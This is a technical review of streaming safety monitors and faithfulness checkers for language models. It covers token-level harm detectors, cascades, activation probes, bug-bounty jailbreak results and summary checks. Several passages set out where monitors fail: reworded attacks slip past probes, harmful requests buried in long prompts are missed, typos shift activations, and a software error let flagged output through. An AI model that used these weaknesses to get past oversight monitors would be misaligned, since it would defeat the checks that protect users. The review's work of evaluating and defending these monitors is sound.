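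Fang and colleagues checked whether detectors stop responses too early. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, chosen because their unsafe parts were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to stop before that token, while NExT-Guard's stops followed roughly the same distribution as the human marks. This doesn't show that NExT-Guard stopped at the right point in each response, since early stops in some could offset late stops in others.

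The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped about half of them within the first 10%. Stopping a harmful response before the harm appears is ideal, but a detector that acts this early must be relying on the prompt, the topic or the tone, and harmless responses can share all of these.

### Harmless text that looks dangerous

Critics of token-by-token detectors say that their verdicts fluctuate, so that one odd score ends a harmless answer. Evidence from Kelp supports this criticism, as does the fact that developers have adopted remedies. Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard both wait for two unsafe verdicts in a row. The Streaming Content Monitor can wait for several harmful tokens, and when Li and colleagues raised the number from one to ten, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Other remedies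 are to judge whole sentences, as SentGuard does, or to smooth the scores over several tokens, which takes less compute.

StreamGuard doesn't seem to raise more false alarms than Qwen3Guard-Stream, although its forecasting could cause them. By design, it gives a high score to any prefix that usually leads to harmful text, even if the particular response was about to turn into a warning. On harmless responses that share a lot of vocabulary with unsafe requests, its false-positive rate was 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

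The objection is stronger when training gives each prefix the score of its most harmful rollout, which raises on-time stops to 95.1% and the false-positive rate to 6.8%. The results also depend on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the unsafe responses on time with Llama 3 8B alone, and 85.9% with Qwen2.5 7B alone. StreamGuard learns to forecast how those models tend to continue a response, so a company whose model usually turns a dangerous opening into safety advice would probably see more false alarms than the tests suggest.

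The rollouts also covered only unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in the researchers' data came from such prompts. The dog example has an innocent prompt, and so do the 160 harmful responses of this kind in FineHarm. StreamGuard may therefore be slow to flag such responses.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms more directly, by getting a second opinion before stopping a response. In the paper's example, a streaming detector may block a response about preventing overdoses as soon as the words "how to overdose" appear.

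FreoStream starts with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model (0.6 billion parameters). When this detector flags a token, a second copy with extra trained weights writes a short prediction of how the response will continue, reasons about the response and prediction together, and judges whether they are safe. The monitor blocks the response only if the second copy also judges it unsafe. To train the second copy, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write predictions and reasoning for truncated responses, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to discard predictions that didn't match the real continuations.

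With GPT-4o as the protected model, the average over-refusal rate on four sets of sensitive but harmless prompts fell from 28.4% to 7.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the second opinion, without which the rate was 28.7%. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, succeeded 12.5% of the time, down from 17.2%. GPT-5 judged the results in both tests.

The lower jailbreak rate comes from further training of the first detector. Wang and colleagues calculate how training on the reasoning examples would change the detector's weights, and keep only the part that points in the same direction as training on ordinary detection examples:

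$$g^{SA} = g^{s} + \lambda_1 c\, g^{s}$$

Here $g^{s}$ is the adjustment from the detection examples, $c$ measures how much the two adjustments agree, and $\lambda_1$ is a fixed weight. The right-hand side is a multiple of $g^{s}$, so the reasoning examples change the size of each training step but not its direction. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the extra detection training.

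Wang and colleagues found that FreoStream's second opinion adds little to the original detector's total running time, because the reasoning runs while the model keeps writing. But the user can read what the model writes in the meantime. A detector of this size takes about 4 milliseconds a token on the hardware used for StreamGuard, so 200 tokens of reasoning would take nearly a second. At 60 tokens a second, the model would write about 50 more tokens before the block. At the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the reasoning would take over 4 seconds and the model would write about 260 more. An application could hold back the text during the reasoning, but then every false flag would cause a pause.

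### Choosing between them

The table below compares the detectors. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so only those for StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream are directly comparable. A "~" marks a delay estimated by assuming that the detector takes as long per token as a StreamGuard model of similar size on an Nvidia H100 chip.

| Detector | Parameters | Training data | When it stops | Accuracy | Delay per token |
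|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 0.5 to 7 billion | 29,000 responses with token and response labels | After 18% of a harmful response, on average | Macro F1 97.5 on FineHarm | ~9 ms (7 billion) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.6 to 8 billion | Responses with the first unsafe token marked | On time in 89.9% of cases | F1 80.4 over six sets | ~9.5 ms (8 billion) |
| StreamGuard | 0.3 to 8 billion | Four public datasets, with 16 rollouts per prefix | On time in 92.6% of cases | F1 81.9 over the same six sets | 9.5 ms (8 billion) |
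| Kelp | 20 million, attached to the protected model | The protected model's responses, with response labels | At the first flagged token | F1 83.3 on WildGuard, 92.5 on S-Eval | 0.42 ms |
| NExT-Guard | 8 billion, plus an autoencoder | A sample of safe and unsafe responses | Near the human-marked start of harm | F1 84.3 over three sets | ~9.5 ms, plus the autoencoder |
| FreoStream | Two copies of 0.6 billion | BeaverTails responses with rewritten prompts and written forecasts | When the reasoning confirms a flag | 12.5% of jailbreaks succeed, 7.2% over-refusal | ~4 ms, plus reasoning after a flag |

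In every comparison here, a detector's developers tested it against rival detectors, and their own came out ahead. Competitors measured Qwen3Guard-Stream's on-time rate, early stops and over-refusal rate. The figures may still be accurate. The StreamGuard researchers ran the Qwen team's released code on the Qwen team's own test set, but they also chose which version of Qwen3Guard-Stream to feature.

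A retest by someone else, even a competitor, is the most useful check on a developer's claims. The Streaming Content Monitor had an F1 of 97.2 for harmful responses on FineHarm, but when Fang and colleagues ran it on other datasets, it scored 83.4 on BeaverTails, 80.4 on Aegis2.0 and 59.8 on SafeRLHF. Most detectors do badly on SafeRLHF, so that score may reflect the dataset's labels more than the detector, but the other two are also well below the original. Kelp's score also dropped in the same retest, to an average of 73.2. This is less surprising, because Kelp is trained on one model's internal states and other models wrote the responses in the public datasets.

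Fang and colleagues call token labels expensive and subjective. They need not be expensive, since a rule and a model produced all the labels for the Streaming Content Monitor without human annotators. The objection that they are subjective has more support. Li and colleagues tried three labelling methods and rejected two, and QwenGuardTest marks a sentence rather than a token because the exact token where harm begins is often unclear. The retests also suggest that labels made without annotators produce a detector that does very well on data labelled in the same way and much less well elsewhere.

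Reading the complete response still gives better verdicts. On the six sets in the table, the versions of Qwen3Guard that wait for the end of the response had an F1 of 83.6, about 2 points above StreamGuard and 3 above the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. A service could use a streaming detector to stop the obvious cases early, then run a slower check on the finished text.

For a company that runs its own model, Kelp adds by far the least overhead of the six, lengthening the generation of 1,024 tokens from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds. When Li, Wu and colleagues replaced every response that Kelp flagged with a refusal, the share of harmful responses fell from 16.5% to 2.0%, and the model's score on a general helpfulness test barely changed, from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. The company would have to train a new Kelp for each model it deploys. Training on responses from a closely related model works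 nearly as well as training on the model's own, but responses from an unrelated model work noticeably worse.

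## Screening everything cheaply and escalating the doubtful cases

The most accurate detectors are large models, and running one on every response wastes compute when nearly all responses are harmless. A cascade screens every response with a detector that uses little compute and runs a large model only on the doubtful ones.

### What a cascade costs

Suppose the cheap detector, or first stage, costs $c_1$ for each exchange (a prompt and its response), and the expensive second stage costs $c_2$. If the first stage escalates a share $f$ of exchanges, the average cost is

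$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a series of monitors that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One is a cascade whose first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1, then

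$$C = 0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$$

The cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that (0.33/0.43), the same share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Halving the escalated share would reduce the cascade's compute only from 43% to 38%, while halving the first stage's compute would reduce it to 27%.

A cascade costs less than running the second stage alone only if $f < 1 - c_1/c_2$, which here means escalating less than two-thirds of traffic. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) extends the formula to any number of stages and points out that a cascade never costs more than running every detector on everything. However, the usual alternative is to run only the best detector, and a cascade can cost more than that.

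The same formula gives the average delay. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity tasks, includes timings for three cascades:

| Task | Cases escalated | First stage alone | Cascade, on average | Second stage alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 7 of 1,000 | 61 ms | 65 ms | 635 ms |
| Agent risk | 21 of 236 | 81 ms | 133 ms | 568 ms |
| Java code review | 89 of 251 | 111 ms | 335 ms | 616 ms |

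The formula predicts averages of 65, 132 and 329 milliseconds, but escalated cases take longer because they have to wait for both stages. The slowest 5% of code reviews took at least 877 milliseconds in the cascade, nearly as long as the 951 milliseconds for the second stage alone. In the earlier example of a chatbot that releases 50 tokens at a time, the monitor had 830 milliseconds for each check. A cascade with the code-review timings would easily keep up on average, but would run late on some of the escalated chunks.

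### Why the first stage can flag freely

A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check. A monitor that refused 10% of all requests would be unusable, but Anthropic's cascade refused only 0.036% of production traffic because its second stage cleared more than 99% of the requests the first stage flagged. The developers could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

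A developer can also make the final verdict less disruptive to users by passing flagged requests to another model instead of refusing them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Fable 5 passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Even a rate of 1% or 2% would annoy many users if each of those sessions ended in a refusal.

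The second stage can't correct a miss, because it never receives the exchange. If the first stage escalates a share $r_1$ of harmful exchanges and the second catches a share $r_2$ of those, the recall of the cascade is

$$R = r_1 r_2$$

With both at 95%, the cascade catches about 90%. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%.

In a streaming monitor, a first stage that scores every token can escalate a response at any point until it ends. It may miss a problem in the second sentence and still escalate at the fifth, but by then the user may have read the second.

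In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade was sometimes slightly more accurate than its second stage alone. The two detectors made different mistakes, so the first screened out some exchanges that the second would have flagged wrongly. The researchers warn that this advantage may disappear if an attacker looks for ways around the weaker detector.

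### Judging the response together with the prompt

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used two classifiers and no cascade. One read the prompt, and the other read the output and gave a new score after every token. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content the monitor should permit or block.

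An early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version blocked 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

A detector can misjudge a model's output if it doesn't see the input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using cached state to retain the prompt as context. They found that their existing input classifier did this well without special training.

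The exchange classifier was harder to get around but used 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now processed the output. The cascade with newer models then cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The newer second stage used about a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier even when run alone, so the cascade structure accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.8. The compute formula gives 2.3 for the cascade structure, and rounding may explain some of the difference.

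### How an activation probe works

The first stage still made up most of the bill, so the researchers replaced it with an activation probe, which reads the numbers that the protected model computes at each of its layers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

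Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ contains the weights and $b$ is a constant. The total before conversion, $z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$, is called the logit. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, 4 means 98% and −4 means 2%. Training finds the values of $W$ and $b$ that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

The protected model has to compute $\psi_t$ anyway, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. Their own probe reads every layer, and versions that read fewer missed more attacks.

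To keep one odd word from causing a false alarm, the researchers average the logits over the last $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They use a window of $M = 16$ tokens, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the other 15 have −4. The first token would score 99.97% by itself, but the average logit is −3.25, a probability of about 4%. When the monitor runs, it uses an exponential moving average because this requires storing only one number rather than the last 16.

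Smoothing works well for long technical answers, where evidence of harm spans many tokens. A phone number can be shorter than the smoothing window, so a monitor for personal data probably needs a different rule.

Training also has to deal with undecided prefixes, like the earlier sentence about the neighbour's barking dog. Each label covers a whole exchange. If half the answers with that opening turn out to be harmful, ordinary training pushes the opening's score toward 50%. The researchers avoid this by weighting the loss toward the tokens with the highest scores:

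$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\, \text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly high scores dominate.

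If a harmful response has smoothed logits of −4 in its opening and 3 in a later passage, each token in the later passage has $e^7$, or about 1,100, times the weight of a token in the opening. Scoring the opening as harmless therefore adds very little to the training loss. In a harmless response, any token that reaches 3 gets the same large weight and a penalty of 3.05, compared with 0.02 for a token at −4, so training strongly discourages confident false alarms.

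StreamGuard is trained to forecast how a prefix will probably continue, while Anthropic's probe is trained to flag text only after evidence appears. The probe should therefore raise fewer false alarms but stop responses somewhat later. The weighting and the smoothing each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most.

### Combining the probe with a second detector

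Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons information from a model. They set every detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the cascade's first-stage text classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to follow it with a second stage.

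In the final system, any exchange whose probe score passes a threshold goes to the Haiku classifier, and the monitor combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −6, the combined score is −1.6, or a probability of 17%. A low classifier score can outweigh a mildly high probe score, but a very high probe score still affects the result.

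Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and Haiku together missed fewer attacks than any other pair. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to report the results, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and Haiku, so the effect is probably small.

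The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. With a first stage that uses almost no compute, the formula gives $C \approx 0.055\,c_2$, about one-eighth of the earlier 0.43. This is consistent with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

The drawback is that the cost now rises in proportion to the escalated share. If a news event doubles the number of suspicious questions, the bill doubles too. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) controls this cost with a method that decides whether to escalate each input as it arrives. The operator can either set a budget for calls to the expensive model or set a level of accuracy and minimise the calls. A threshold set on past traffic may miss either target when the traffic changes.

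### How much the monitors improved

The table compares the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. "Old design" is the researchers' own version of the 2025 arrangement, with separate input and output classifiers. The computation figures are relative to this design. The attack column gives the number of serious vulnerabilities that hired attackers found.

| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack queries |
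|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the extra compute at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less compute, since the second-stage classifier uses the same amount whichever model it protects.

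Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares figures from two different kinds of measurement. The old design in the table had already reached 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it uses little compute.

For the attack tests, Anthropic gave participants access to a guarded model and asked them to find a single method for getting it to answer eight questions about weapons. Language models first wrote a marking scheme for each question, based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded one, and a method that got more than five such answers counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round. The researchers excluded participants whose queries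 the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, to avoid counting people who were using the free access for something else.

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on one discovery in 198,000 queries, which is very little evidence. At the text cascade's rate, that many queries would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about half the time. The evidence of improvement over the old design is stronger, but chance could still explain it, since the old design's rate would produce one discovery or none about 12% of the time over the same number of queries. Both calculations treat queries as independent, which overstates the evidence because each participant sent many related queries.

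The rounds also differed because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice material and raised the rewards before testing the text cascade. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal method against the text cascade, meaning one that gets fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. No one found a universal method against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

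The 2025 tests exposed a different weakness, in the system around the classifier. One participant seemed to have beaten the monitor completely, but Sharma and colleagues found that a software error was letting up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output.

### Long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied prompts and left for future work probes that interrupt a response partway. Their main finding concerns length, which also matters for output.

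The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that buried a harmful request in a large body of code. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt nearly always missed the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 900 tokens supplies only a thousandth of the scores being averaged. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did little better.

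Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt gives the probe many chances to produce one high score. The design that the researchers chose for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

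Here $v_j$ is the harm score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. (The full version uses ten sets of weights.)

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
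| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a detector | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts worked well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The ten-token design performed nearly as well on long prompts after training on short ones.

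The last column covers attacks that another model reworded to make them harder to recognise. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of them. It still ranks well in the paper's overall score, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A builder who is more worried about misses would need to recalculate the ranking with a heavier penalty for them.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts escalated, the cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error are wide. The cascade can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms, because it flags the highest-scoring prompts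 without a Gemini check. Skipping that check for obvious attacks saves little money, since attacks are rare. For most services, Anthropic's practice of escalating everything above a single threshold seems the better default.

Long responses cause similar trouble. *TRACE* (2026) compares a new streaming detector with Kelp, the small network attached to the protected model. On one of the two test sets, most false alarms from both detectors came from the longest fifth of harmless responses. A service that mainly writes long reports could therefore have a much higher false alarm rate than the overall rate in the test.

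*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) traces many such errors to isolated keywords, so its probe flags text as harmful only when several separate passages support that verdict. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, recall improved by about 36% over the best earlier streaming probes. The rule makes sense for detailed instructions but would tend to miss a home address, which appears only once.

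### When traffic changes

A probe can also fail when users write differently from the people or models that produced its training examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train probes on synthetic text. It finds that the amount a probe needs depends on how much of the real traffic the examples cover. Thousands of variations on the same polite, well-spelled question would therefore prepare a probe poorly for actual users.

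*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply changes the model's activations at the misspelled token, and that the effect fades over the next few tokens. Some deployed probes read only the final token of a prompt, so a typo near the end could change their output. Averaging over a window of tokens should reduce the problem, because one disturbed token then counts for less.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probes give stable scores when the text is fixed, but that the generated text depends on how many requests the server processes together. At the 16-bit precision tested, changing this number altered the first token of 2.1% of responses and the twentieth token of a quarter of them. At 32-bit precision, the responses didn't change. A developer who reruns a flagged request may therefore get a different answer and no flag, so it helps to store the original text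 and scores.

### Without access to the model's internals

Only those who run a model can put a probe on it. Anthropic and Google built the probes described above for their own models, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company added "activation classifiers" for cyber abuse to GPT-5.6's safeguards. As with Kelp, the developer has to train a new probe for each model.

A customer who receives only text can still build a cascade from two text classifiers. In tests on prompts alone, with older Claude models, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a simple probe was about as accurate as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the protected model. If a classifier of that size screens everything and passes 10% to one that costs 25% as much as the protected model, the total is 2 + 0.10 × 25, or 4.5% of the model's cost. That is several times the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates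 for its final system, but less than a fifth of the 25% for running the larger classifier on everything. A separate classifier also delays output somewhat, because it can start only after the model has written the text.

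## Checking summaries against their source as they are written

The detectors described so far look for harmful text and can compare it only with the user's prompt. A monitor that checks a summary also has the source document. That document is complete before the model starts writing, so the monitor can compare each new sentence with all of it.

### What can go wrong in a summary

A summary is faithful if it contains only what its source supports. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality, which is agreement with real-world facts. If a company report gives the wrong founding year, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false, so faithfulness checks can't catch errors in the source. If the summary adds that Madrid is the capital of Spain and the report doesn't mention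 this, the addition is strictly speaking unfaithful, even though it is true.

An unfaithful sentence may contradict the source or add something the source doesn't mention. It may also combine real details wrongly, for example by presenting one event as the cause of another when the source only mentions both. An omission is harder to detect, because every sentence can be faithful even when the summary leaves out something important.

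Researchers disagree about how strict to be. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its model judge to accept only what the source directly supports or trivially implies, and to reject a sentence when in doubt. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) also allow broader wording and reasonable conclusions. If the source gives a 4% rise in revenue, "revenue rose modestly" passes under the lenient rule but might fail under the strict one. A builder has to choose a rule before choosing a detector, because a detector trained on strict labels will seem to raise false alarms to someone who prefers the lenient rule.

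### Turning a stream of text into verdicts

The monitor first divides the stream into sentences and can hold each one back until its check finishes, as SentGuard does. Checking small pieces matters more for summaries than for short answers. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that the detector HHEM worked well on short answers but struggled with summaries, where the errors tend to be in small parts of a longer passage.

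Many systems then split each sentence into claims that a detector can check separately. "Revenue rose 4% because of strong sales in Europe" contains three claims: revenue rose 4%, sales in Europe were strong, and those sales caused the rise. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) instructs the model to keep every detail that could make a claim true or false, such as a quantity, a condition or the word "not". It also instructs the model not to consult the source while splitting, because the model might otherwise correct an error, and the monitor would then approve a claim that isn't in the summary.

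Next, the monitor searches the source for the relevant passage and scores whether that passage supports the claim. A common tool for this is an entailment classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.

HallDetect, the system that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, avoids having to pick a single passage. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which gives 31 chunks of five different sizes, and runs the classifier on each of them. The score for a claim $c$ is

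$$s(c) = \max_k P_{\text{support}}(k, c) - \max_k P_{\text{contradict}}(k, c)$$

where $k$ ranges over the chunks. The best supporting chunk and the best contradicting chunk can be different. A claim with clear support might score 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, and one that the source contradicts 0.03 − 0.95 = −0.92. An addition that the source never mentions gets low values for both, perhaps 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the score separates additions from contradictions.

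For a complete response with $n$ claims, HallDetect calculates

$$1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

and flags the response if the result is above 0.5 or if any claim scores zero or less. This can miss an unsupported addition in a long summary. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.02, the result is only 0.35. A real-time monitor can avoid the problem by judging each claim individually, which it has to do anyway if it wants a verdict before the summary ends.

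After checking a sentence, the application can release it, release it with a warning mark, or have the model rewrite it. If the model kept writing during the check, it may also have to rewrite later sentences that build on the error.

### A worked example

Suppose the source is this short (invented) company report. Guidance is the company's own forecast for the year.

> Third-quarter revenue rose 4%, from $350 million to $364 million. Sales grew fastest in Europe. The company opened two warehouses in Spain. Its full-year guidance is unchanged.

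The model writes this summary:

> Third-quarter revenue reached $364 million. That was a rise of 14%. Europe was the fastest-growing market. The company also opened two warehouses in Spain.

The second sentence has a wrong figure, and the summary leaves out the guidance. The table shows what an ideal check could establish at each point.

| Summary so far | What a check can establish |
|---|---|
| "Third-quarter revenue reached $364 million." | The source supports this. |
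| "That was a rise of 14" | Nothing yet, because "million dollars" would make it correct. |
| "That was a rise of 14%" | The source contradicts this. |
| "Europe was the fastest-growing market." | The source supports this. The guidance is missing but could still follow. |
| "The company also opened two warehouses in Spain." | The source supports this. The guidance could still follow. |
| End of the response | The summary omits the guidance. |

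The wrong figure becomes detectable one token before the end of its sentence, so checking every token would have almost no advantage here over checking each sentence. The advantage would be greater if the sentence continued for another 30 words.

A detector also can't check the sentence "That was a rise of 14%" in isolation, because what rose is named in the previous sentence. The monitor can send the detector both sentences, or have a model rewrite the claim as "Third-quarter revenue rose 14%".

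The summary has about 40 tokens, which take two-thirds of a second to generate at 60 tokens a second. The application could therefore hold the whole summary and check it for both errors before showing it. Checking one sentence at a time becomes worthwhile for longer summaries, such as a two-page summary of a contract.

### Small models that check one sentence at a time

*MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a small model could check claims about as well as the best large models of its time. Its developers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences taken together. They then made versions with one of the two sentences removed, which left the claim unsupported. Training on both versions trains the detector to check for all the evidence a claim needs.

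MiniCheck's developers tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that pass and the share of unsupported claims that the detector catches. Guessing gives 50%. The largest version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, the best earlier small detector. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. At the hardware price they assumed, $0.24 buys about 18 minutes of computing, or roughly 80 milliseconds per claim.

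Progress on this benchmark has since been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on the same ten datasets for Qwen3-32B, an open model about 40 times the size of MiniCheck. Qwen3-32B's scores average 76.7%. Newer and larger models may do better, but they would take longer to run.

An accuracy of around 75% is too low for a monitor that stops the summary at every flag. If a detector wrongly flagged a quarter of faithful sentences, a faithful four-sentence summary would raise at least one false alarm about 68% of the time, assuming independent errors. Detectors like these are better suited to marking doubtful sentences or sending them to a more accurate detector.

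The MiniCheck experiments also suggest that splitting sentences into separate claims before checking them has little benefit. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while making the checks two to four times as expensive. In a live system, splitting also delays the verdict. A model that restates a 20-token sentence as separate claims has to write at least 20 tokens, which takes a third of a second at 60 tokens a second.

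Oukelmoun and colleagues still split sentences into claims, partly because this shows exactly which claim failed and which part of the source contradicts it. They report that HallDetect did better than other methods using a similar amount of computation on three of four benchmarks, but they have not yet compared it with MiniCheck. A real-time monitor should probably check whole sentences by default and split only those that fail.

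### Checking a sentence before it ends

Entailment classifiers normally train on complete sentences, so they have the same trouble with prefixes as the harm detectors discussed earlier. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) counts a prefix as supported if the source would support at least one sensible completion of it. Under this rule, "That was a rise of 14" passes and "That was a rise of 14%" fails. The rule avoids the forecasting that StreamGuard does, because a prefix passes even if the model will probably complete it in a way the source doesn't support.

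Harary and colleagues trained a detector with 1 billion parameters, MiniTruePrefixes, on summaries in which GPT-4 had located or planted the errors. They tested it on prefixes from two datasets with human labels. On news summaries into which a model had inserted small changes, its F1 for detecting unsupported prefixes was 78.1, compared with 72.9 for MiniCheck. On errors that models had made on their own, MiniTruePrefixes scored 47.6 and MiniCheck 33.3. These lower scores are a better guide to how the detectors would perform in practice, because a monitor would face errors of this second kind.

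Accuracy was especially poor near the start of a sentence. In the first third, MiniTruePrefixes had an F1 of 27.0, compared with 4.9 for a version not trained on prefixes. Waiting for the end of the sentence usually delays the text by less than a second and makes the check much more accurate.

The detector may be more useful for preventing errors than for reporting them. Before the model chooses each token, MiniTruePrefixes scores the likely candidates, and the software lowers the chances of any candidate with a support probability $p$ below 0.5:

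$$\ell' = \ell + \lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's own score for the token and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$ and $2.2\lambda$ at $p = 0.1$. In the paper's example, the model was about to give a goalkeeper's first name as "Jeremy", and the penalty led it to write "Nicky", the name in the source.

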